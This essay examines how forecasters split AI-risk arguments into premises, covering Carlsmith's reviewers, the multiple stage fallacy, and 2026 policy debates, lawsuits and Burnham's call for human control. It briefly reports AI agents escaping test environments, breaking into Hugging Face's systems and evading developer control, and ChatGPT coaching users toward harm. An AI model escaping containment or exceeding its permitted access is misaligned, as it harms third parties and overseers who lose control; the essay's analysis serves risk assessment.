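*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) eventually included comments from 12 reviewers, most of whom gave their own probability for each premise. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002 percent (one in five million), by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, by Nate Soares. The middle estimate was about 3 percent.

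Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. The table compares their median answers with the answers of Carlsmith and two of his reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
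| Such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| Nearly everyone loses power for good | 40% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | no answer | 70% | 40% |
| All the premises multiplied | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
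| Overall estimate given | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2 percent, but they disagree about almost every step. Wallace doubts such AI will exist by 2070 but expects great damage if people build and use unsafe versions of it. The engineer thinks it will probably exist by then and safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, but expects people to prevent serious damage. News that such AI had arrived would raise Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's.

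The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises. On their figures, the chance that all three are true is 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. Their total is still lower because they expect people to stop the damage before it spreads. They also gave the last premise only 40 percent. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) considered this premise largely a matter of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. If he adopted their figure for this premise alone, his total would fall from about 5 percent to 2 percent without any change in what he expects to happen.

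Splitting an argument also makes a forecast easier to update. Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave the first premise 25 percent and reached a total of 0.5 percent. He later expected powerful AI by 2027. If he raised the first premise to 100 percent and left the others alone, his total would be about 2 percent. But he would have reason to reconsider the others too, because AI that arrives decades early leaves less time for safety research.

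### How a list of steps can make the answer too low

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the case that AI could kill everyone, argues against estimating probabilities this way. He uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, or about a 2 percent chance of surviving all six. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. Two more stages at 50 percent would have given him a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but he was at 74 percent on prediction markets.

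Yudkowsky identifies three errors that often occur together. People forget to assume the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of each new one. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also avoid numbers near 0 or 100 percent, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost any event seem improbable.

Suppose a disaster requires six steps and a person gives each an 80 percent chance. If the steps have nothing to do with one another, the chance of all six is:

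0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent

Now suppose the steps depend on a shared unknown, such as how hard it is to control AI. If control is hard, each step has a 95 percent chance. If it is easier, each has a 65 percent chance. The person thinks both cases equally likely, so each step taken alone still has an 80 percent chance. But the chance of all six is now:

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent

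Each step that happens is evidence that control is hard, which makes the next step more likely. After five steps have happened, the sixth has a 91 percent chance. Someone who assigns 80 percent to each of the six steps has not accounted for this.

Alternatives to a failed step can raise the estimate even more. Suppose the six steps are again unrelated, but whenever one fails there is a 50 percent chance that something else does the same job. Each step then has a 90 percent chance of being passed or replaced (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), and the total is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Someone who gives every step 80 percent could therefore reach 26, 41 or 53 percent, depending on how the steps are related and whether they have alternatives.

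The 41 percent figure is also an average of two very different estimates, a 74 percent chance of disaster if control is hard and an 8 percent chance if it is easier. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread around estimates of AI catastrophe matters at least as much as the central figures. In this example, finding out how hard control is would be far more useful than refining the 41 percent.

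### Is it really a fallacy?

Some forecasters got lower totals from the steps than they would have given directly. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, was surprised that his premises implied only a 0.4 percent risk. He recalled in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted a couple of percent, and he thought the number of steps might have biased the result. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave figures that multiply to 44 percent but put the overall risk at 65 percent, partly because he was wary of the multiple stage fallacy.

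The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1 percent is about five times the product of their medians. This gap is weaker evidence, since each median may come from a different person. In a version of the question with only two steps, they gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 6 percent chance that AI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4 percent, although over a much longer period.

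These gaps don't show which method is more accurate. Garfinkel's direct guess may have been too high because the disaster made a good story, and the product may have been too low because he underestimated how closely the steps were linked. The forecasts run to 2070, so we can't score them yet. Carlsmith points out that estimating the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

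Multiplying conditional probabilities is also mathematically correct, as several readers told Yudkowsky. One reader, who had competed in a large forecasting competition, remembered the best forecasters using the method all the time. Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. His estimate of 25 percent after four stages is more useful evidence against the numbers he chose, because by then market prices reflected how well Trump was doing. It shows how hard it is to predict how much a surprise will change one's mind.

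A more recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone has made these errors. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and split its argument into five steps. He gave a 90 percent chance that people would ever build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training would fail to align them, 30 percent that better methods would fail too, 40 percent that people would not shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80 percent that it could then defeat humanity:

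0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percent

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple stage fallacy and explained that each of his numbers assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that knowing about the fallacy was not enough to avoid it. If ordinary training had failed, alignment would probably be harder than Bentham's Bulldog now thinks, which is a reason to worry more about the better methods too. If he put both their chance of failure and the chance that people would not shut the AI down at 60 percent, his total would be 7.8 percent. Whether so large a change is justified depends on facts about AI that the list of steps doesn't provide.

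Harms also pointed to dangers outside the five steps. Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance of catastrophic misuse of an AI that obeyed its users at 8 percent, about three times his 2.6 percent estimate for misalignment. Treating 2.6 percent as his estimate of the total danger would therefore leave out most of the risk he sees.

### How a list of routes can make the answer too high

People can also split an outcome into different ways it might happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people judge how likely an event is from its description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Someone asked how likely death by accident is may think mainly of car crashes. If the question mentions traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident, they think of more ways to die and tend to give a higher number.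 Psychologists call listing the possibilities like this unpacking.

The researchers tested whether people give high estimates because they take the mention of a cause as a hint that it is common. They asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digits were plainly random, so they gave no such hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

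Suppose someone gives AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction. When asked about particular causes, the same person might give 3 percent to an AI-designed virus, 2 percent to AI taking over weapons, 2 percent to a slow loss of control over food and energy, and 1 percent to everything else. These answers add up to 8 percent, though the person has learned nothing new about AI. The higher number may be a better estimate if the person had forgotten about viruses at first, or a worse one if 1 or 2 percent felt like the smallest reasonable answer.

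*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this problem to Yudkowsky's. Ten routes to disaster with a 2 percent chance each give a total chance of 20 percent if only one can happen, or about 18 percent if they are independent. A writer can therefore alarm readers by listing more routes or reassure them by listing more steps.

A reader who unpacks the ways disaster could be avoided, such as alignment succeeding, people switching a dangerous AI off, or governments banning it in time, will probably give disaster a lower chance. This may help explain why the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project failed to agree. The sceptics thought of many things that had to go wrong for disaster to happen, while the concerned group thought of many that had to go right to prevent it.

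Splitting survival into steps can also produce an absurd result. Harms imagined someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and, without any evidence about AI, gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each because that sounds suitably cautious. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the chance of disaster is 63 percent.

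We can't correct these biases with a standard adjustment. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite sometimes add up to more than 100 percent and sometimes to less. Support theory predicts that they add up to exactly 100 percent.

### When beliefs about AI form a world view

Narayanan and Kapoor described "AI as Normal Technology" as stating "a worldview rather than defending a proposition". If people mostly think about AI through worldviews, a list of premises may leave out the source of their disagreement. Someone who believes the world resists sudden change will expect slow adoption, a slow takeoff and plenty of warning before a disaster, perhaps without ever having thought about the three separately.

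Soares also argues from a broad picture. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent to the three premises of one version of the argument, which multiply to about 77 percent. He then described the beliefs behind these figures, such as that AI's abilities may jump suddenly as its thinking becomes deeper. He meant these beliefs as general assumptions that made each premise seem likely to him, not as steps that all had to be true.

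Two beliefs can reasonably move together if the truth of one affects the other. Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, presumably because researchers would have longer to prepare. Beliefs can also reasonably move together if the same evidence bears on both. If AI agents began to run good research projects without help, we should expect powerful AI sooner and take a fast takeoff more seriously, since AI research needs the same skills. We would learn much less about whether the agents' goals were good, and almost nothing about how well governments would respond.

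Beliefs can also be correlated for poor reasons. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. Sceptics may be influenced by their friends and colleagues in the same way. If a person's circle agrees about both takeoff and alignment, the two beliefs may seem connected to that person even though no argument links them.

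One way to tell the difference is to name the supposed link and imagine that it is settled. In the example of six steps at 80 percent, the steps are correlated only because the person doesn't know how hard control is. If they knew, learning about one step should no longer change their estimates of the others. If it still would, they either have some other reason for linking the steps or are bundling them. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith similarly asked how Soares's odds would change if takeoff were slower, or if it were harder for a single AI to gain an overwhelming advantage.

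The same test works on the view that AI is normal technology. If AI turned out to be much better than trained people at forecasting elections, Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to doubt that human ability is close to the limit in such areas, but hospitals might still take just as long to adopt new tools. Defending or abandoning the whole view after such a result would mean treating several claims as one. A world view can be a good source of forecasts, but each forecast still needs to be checked separately.

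### Rules for splitting an argument

Several rules follow from these results:

1. Estimate the total directly before splitting the argument, then compare the two answers. Garfinkel learned something from the gap between 0.4 percent and a couple of percent. Averaging the two would have hidden it.
2. Make a separate step only where different evidence bears on it. One reader of Carlsmith's reviews noted that anyone can add harmless conditions, such as that the universe won't suddenly collapse. Ten of these at a modest 99 percent each would cut the answer by almost a tenth.
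3. Treat each earlier step as news. Before estimating the fifth, imagine reading that the first four have happened, and ask what must have been true about AI for them to happen.
4. Allow probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent where the evidence supports them. Leaving a step out amounts to giving it 100 percent, so 98 percent is not an especially bold answer.
5. Include ways round each step and routes outside the list. Carlsmith thought his total should be a percentage point or two higher to cover disasters that didn't quite fit his premises.
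6. Split the good outcome as well as the bad one. Carlsmith rewrote his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe and made sure that the answers came to 95 percent. If the chances of disaster and safety don't add up to 100 percent, at least one of the lists needs more work.
7. Keep judgments of value apart from forecasts, as Carlsmith did with his last premise, so that readers can replace one without changing the other.
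8. Publish the steps and a range along with the total. "Five percent" tells a reader much less than the six premises and a range of 1 to 40 percent.

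## Which policies depend on which claims?

We can split the case for a policy into separate claims, as we do with a forecast, by asking what would have to be true for the policy to do more good than harm. A rule that companies must report serious AI accidents makes sense as long as such accidents happen. The case for a long halt to work on more capable AI usually depends on several disputed forecasts all being right.

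In the table, "yes" means that the usual argument for the policy fails if the claim is false.

| Policy | Useful now? | Powerful soon? | Fast takeoff? | Misaligned? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No | No | No | No | Some AI systems do harm, however weak they are |
| Independent safety tests | No | No | No | Only for tests of a model's goals | Misuse and unreliable products are also reasons to test |
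| Worker retraining | Yes, or employers must think so | No, and very powerful AI could defeat it | No | No | Other jobs must exist |
| Basic income, as a response to AI | No | Yes | No | No | AI must spread widely |
| Limits on computing power for training | No | Yes | No, but it adds urgency | Yes, unless the worry is misuse | Chips must be a real bottleneck |
| A long pause on more capable AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse or mass unemployment could support a different case |

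Incident reporting is the easiest policy to defend. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who blame misaligned agents or careless engineers can both want companies to report such events, and the reports would help show which group is right. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to do this, although LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the scope of the duty is legally uncertain.

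Independent tests need few assumptions too, but what testers should look for depends on which claims one accepts. Checking whether a system wrongly refuses people benefits requires no forecast, whereas searching for hidden goals makes sense only if misalignment is at least possible. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

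Retraining is unusual because it works only if one of the claims is false, or at least doesn't come true too soon. It helps a translator who loses work to AI only if there is another job that AI can't do as well. By contrast, the argument that AI makes basic income necessary is weak unless AI takes over a large share of all work.

The case for a long pause depends on the most claims. If AI is far from powerful, there is little to stop. If takeoff is slow, governments can wait for clear signs of trouble before acting. If AI reliably does what people want, a pause mostly delays its benefits, though it might still be worth having to prevent misuse.

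If someone gives three claims a 50 percent chance each and, for simplicity, treats them as independent, a policy that makes sense if any one of them is true has an 87.5 percent chance of being the right choice (1 − 0.5³). A policy that needs all three, such as a pause, has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5³). A pause could still be justified at 12.5 percent, since people insure their homes against fires much less likely than that. But its benefit if all three claims are true would have to be at least eight times the losses it causes.

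CFG, a think tank in Brussels, used a similar idea to choose policies for Europe. It described five possible futures, including an arms race between the United States and China, a market dominated by a few companies, and international cooperation, and then picked twenty policies that perform well in all of them. This protects a government from planning for the wrong future. It also favours modest measures, because it excludes any drastic policy that is essential in one future but wasteful in the other four.

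### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to their survey on AI and the economy whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. The table gives the share who said yes to each policy except one.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
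| Unemployment benefit: 75% of former salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The sixth policy was a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the government would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year to speed up AI research. Economists expected it to raise growth more than any of the others, but fewer of them supported it than supported retraining.

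All the groups liked retraining, but the public was more than four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee. Different expectations about AI can hardly explain that gap, because the public thought rapid AI progress only slightly more likely than economists did. Economists also expected a job guarantee to raise the share of adults in the labour force more than any other policy on the list, so they must have objected to something else, such as its cost, its effect on private employers or the idea of the government as employer of last resort.

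The researchers asked about the policies' effects both overall and under rapid progress, but asked about support only once, without specifying a scenario. An economist who would oppose a basic income in any future would therefore give the same answer, no, as one who would favour it if AI took over most work but thinks this unlikely by 2030. Some respondents wrote that basic income would become inevitable under rapid progress, but the survey can't show how many would support it in that case.

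Support for retraining, the most popular policy, might also depend on the scenario. Several economists worried that AI could advance faster than people can retrain. But the median economist expected retraining to add 1 percentage point to the labour force by 2030 under rapid progress, compared with 0.5 points in the overall forecast. Rapid progress could therefore either raise or lower support for retraining.

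The questions also tied each benefit to a way to pay for it. The basic income came with a 15 percent tax on all goods and services, and this tax was one of economists' main objections. Someone who wanted to fund a basic income by taxing wealth might have said no, because a yes meant accepting the policy "with at most minor alterations". A clearer survey would ask about the benefit and the tax separately, and repeat both questions for slow, moderate and rapid progress.

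### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, a question most earlier debates had left for the distant future. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke up for human control.

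Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he complained that the Axios article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, even if a more centralised authority could decide faster.

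Evidence that AI drives more safely than people do is not evidence that it should set tax rates. People can agree on what it means to drive well, and they can count crashes to see whether a machine is better at it. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a government has struck the right balance between low taxes and good hospitals, because people want different things.

But Amodei's distinction doesn't settle all the cases that Mills collected. In February Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and most of those are tasks. But in a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is much closer to governing, even if people supplied the values. Delegating many separate tasks can also shift control to AI. A government that uses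 AI to draft its budget, assess benefit claims and brief its ministers might still hold elections but make few real decisions. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that within a few decades nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

Much of the proposal's persuasiveness depends on assuming AI that is both safe and far more capable than people. The two sides disagreed mainly about a value judgment, whether people should keep the final say even when a machine would decide better, rather than about misalignment. Amodei has said that there will be many cases where people should keep the final say. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two men's stated positions are close.

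Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed. The phrases are vague enough to cover a ban on AI judges, a requirement for a human driver in every taxi and a limit on AI research.

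Amodei wants that last limit too, but for a different reason. He fears that if AI builds its successors with too little supervision, its abilities could grow too fast for people to control or adapt to. This argument depends on takeoff speed, and someone who would never let AI govern anything could still reject it. It is also awkward for his own company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that Claude was already writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase in September.

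### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They argue that the companies have violated California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance.

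According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The list covers takeoff speed, near-term power, and things that have already happened. The headline of the plaintiffs' press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions only the spread of bioweapons and cyberattacks, which most readers will probably take to mean misuse.

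The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk told Fox News in 2023 that it could bring "civilization destruction", and Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". These remarks are good evidence that the companies knew of a possible danger, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Altman was speaking years before ChatGPT, and Amodei's figure covers very bad futures from any cause.

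The strongest evidence in the case is that AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, which the plaintiffs argue interferes with the use of property. But a court could accept all of that and order only that companies keep such agents away from the open internet. The plaintiffs' request to stop development altogether also depends on the claims that later models will be more dangerous and that their makers won't be able to control them. It therefore rests mainly on near-term power and misalignment.

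Two other cases have a similar gap between the harm and the remedy. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Besides financial penalties, the states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. If a chatbot gives a teenager terrible advice, that is a good reason to penalise its maker, but it is little evidence about whether AI can improve itself. Florida accuses OpenAI of harming children, and has asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The case for that order depends on fewer forecasts, since someone who expects chatbots to improve only slightly could still want an outsider to check them.

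Unlike a complete halt, the order the states request would apply only to self-improving models, and would lapse if OpenAI could show that they were aligned. It would therefore do much less harm than a halt if the fears about either takeoff or misalignment turned out to be wrong.

### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the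 hands of bad actors.

The urgency of the call depends on a claim about takeoff speed. Burnham warned that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, drawing on a letter from the AI Security Institute that he quoted to a parliamentary committee. The institute was more cautious in the passages that Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. It wrote that AI was helping to build new models and that there was evidence of acceleration, but that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". It believed, again with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control them. Burnham read these doubts aloud to the committee, but his office left them out of its announcement.

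The call also depends on misalignment being a serious possibility, because fast progress would be much less alarming if people knew how to keep AI under control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute reported that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

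Burnham supported his case with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably made possible. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. These examples of misuse are a strong argument for better defences, such as his plan to make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but they don't show that AI is about to escape control.

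If AI progress slowed before the 2027 summit, the talk of a tipping point would look mistaken, but the case for incident reports and independent checks would remain. The word "always" is harder to defend with a forecast, because it rules out handing over control even to an AI shown to be safe. That is the same value judgment as in the argument between Wang, Altman and Amodei.

### Where opposing camps have found agreement

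In August 2024, Arnold and Toner argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" was holding back AI regulation. According to CSET's summary, they proposed six policies that both camps could support: more expertise in government, better measurement of AI, independent audits, disclosure, incident tracking, and legal liability. None of these requires the camps to agree about the risk of extinction. For example, an auditor checking a hiring program for bias needs much the same legal access as one checking a model for dangerous abilities.

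*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree more deeply, especially about whether AI can rapidly improve itself. In July 2025, some members of the two teams spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

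Much of their agreement depends on how they define "strong AGI", which is AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI is built, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it is coming. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

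They nevertheless agreed that developers should be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should examine models during and after training, the law should protect whistleblowers, and governments should build their own expertise. They also agreed that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that everyone should treat any AI system as possibly misaligned, because alignment is unsolved and tests often miss misalignment. Both sides want governments to watch for a secret burst of self-improvement, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one would lead to superintelligence.

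One of their shared forecasts already looks wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but according to Mills, breakthroughs in mathematics were convincing insiders by November 2026 that superintelligence was imminent. This hardly affects the policies, because the case for audits and whistleblower protection never depended on AI staying weak.

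The statement doesn't recommend a pause or limits on computing power, and the two sides still disagree about which measures would be enough if strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI even without perfect alignment. The *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. They also think people might one day reasonably hand important decisions to AI, once it has been rigorously shown to be safe. The AI Futures Project's earlier reply to "AI as Normal Technology" also rejected setting some dangers aside as "speculative". Both sides can rely on the policies they share for the next few years, but those policies don't settle whether to adopt more drastic ones.

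### The political case for bundling

Campaigners have a good reason not to separate the claims. Few voters will join a movement about takeoff speed, but many worry about jobs, children, electricity bills or human dignity, and a slogan such as "keep humans in control" covers all of these concerns. In March 2026, groups from the left, the right and several religions jointly demanded human control over AI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology, also launched an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in five states where it said AI was already affecting the economy. The groups probably would not have formed a coalition if they had first had to agree on whether AI will be misaligned.

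The coalition's demands may not match its members' fears. The groups asked for a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Labels could help against fraud and fake news but would do nothing to slow a fast takeoff. Liability might make companies more careful, but only if courts can still punish executives after the harm.

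Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, expects specialists to lose influence in alliances like this. He argues in *The Night Before Preemption* that as more voters care about AI, economic populists will speak for those who fear for their jobs, and politicians who dislike technology will project their wider concerns onto AI. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he warns that both the people most worried about AI safety and those who want faster progress could end up with little influence in their own coalitions.

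Bundling claims also means that one wrong claim can discredit the rest. If campaigners argue for audits because superintelligence will arrive in 2027, and it doesn't, their opponents can use the missed date against the audits. *AI 2027* faces some of this risk because of its title, since by the time of the joint statement even the earliest of its authors' median dates was 2030. Campaigners who call AI useless have the same problem whenever it does something impressive. Bundling hurts companies too. Mills found that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI, because they feared it would feed public anger at the whole technology.

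A coalition can avoid much of this by agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons. A trade union might want independent tests because employers use unreliable software to assess staff, a church because chatbots give advice to lonely teenagers, and a safety researcher because a future model might hide its goals. If the researcher turns out to be wrong, the union and the church still have their reasons. They would find it harder to defend the tests if all three had told the public that the tests were needed to prevent extinction.
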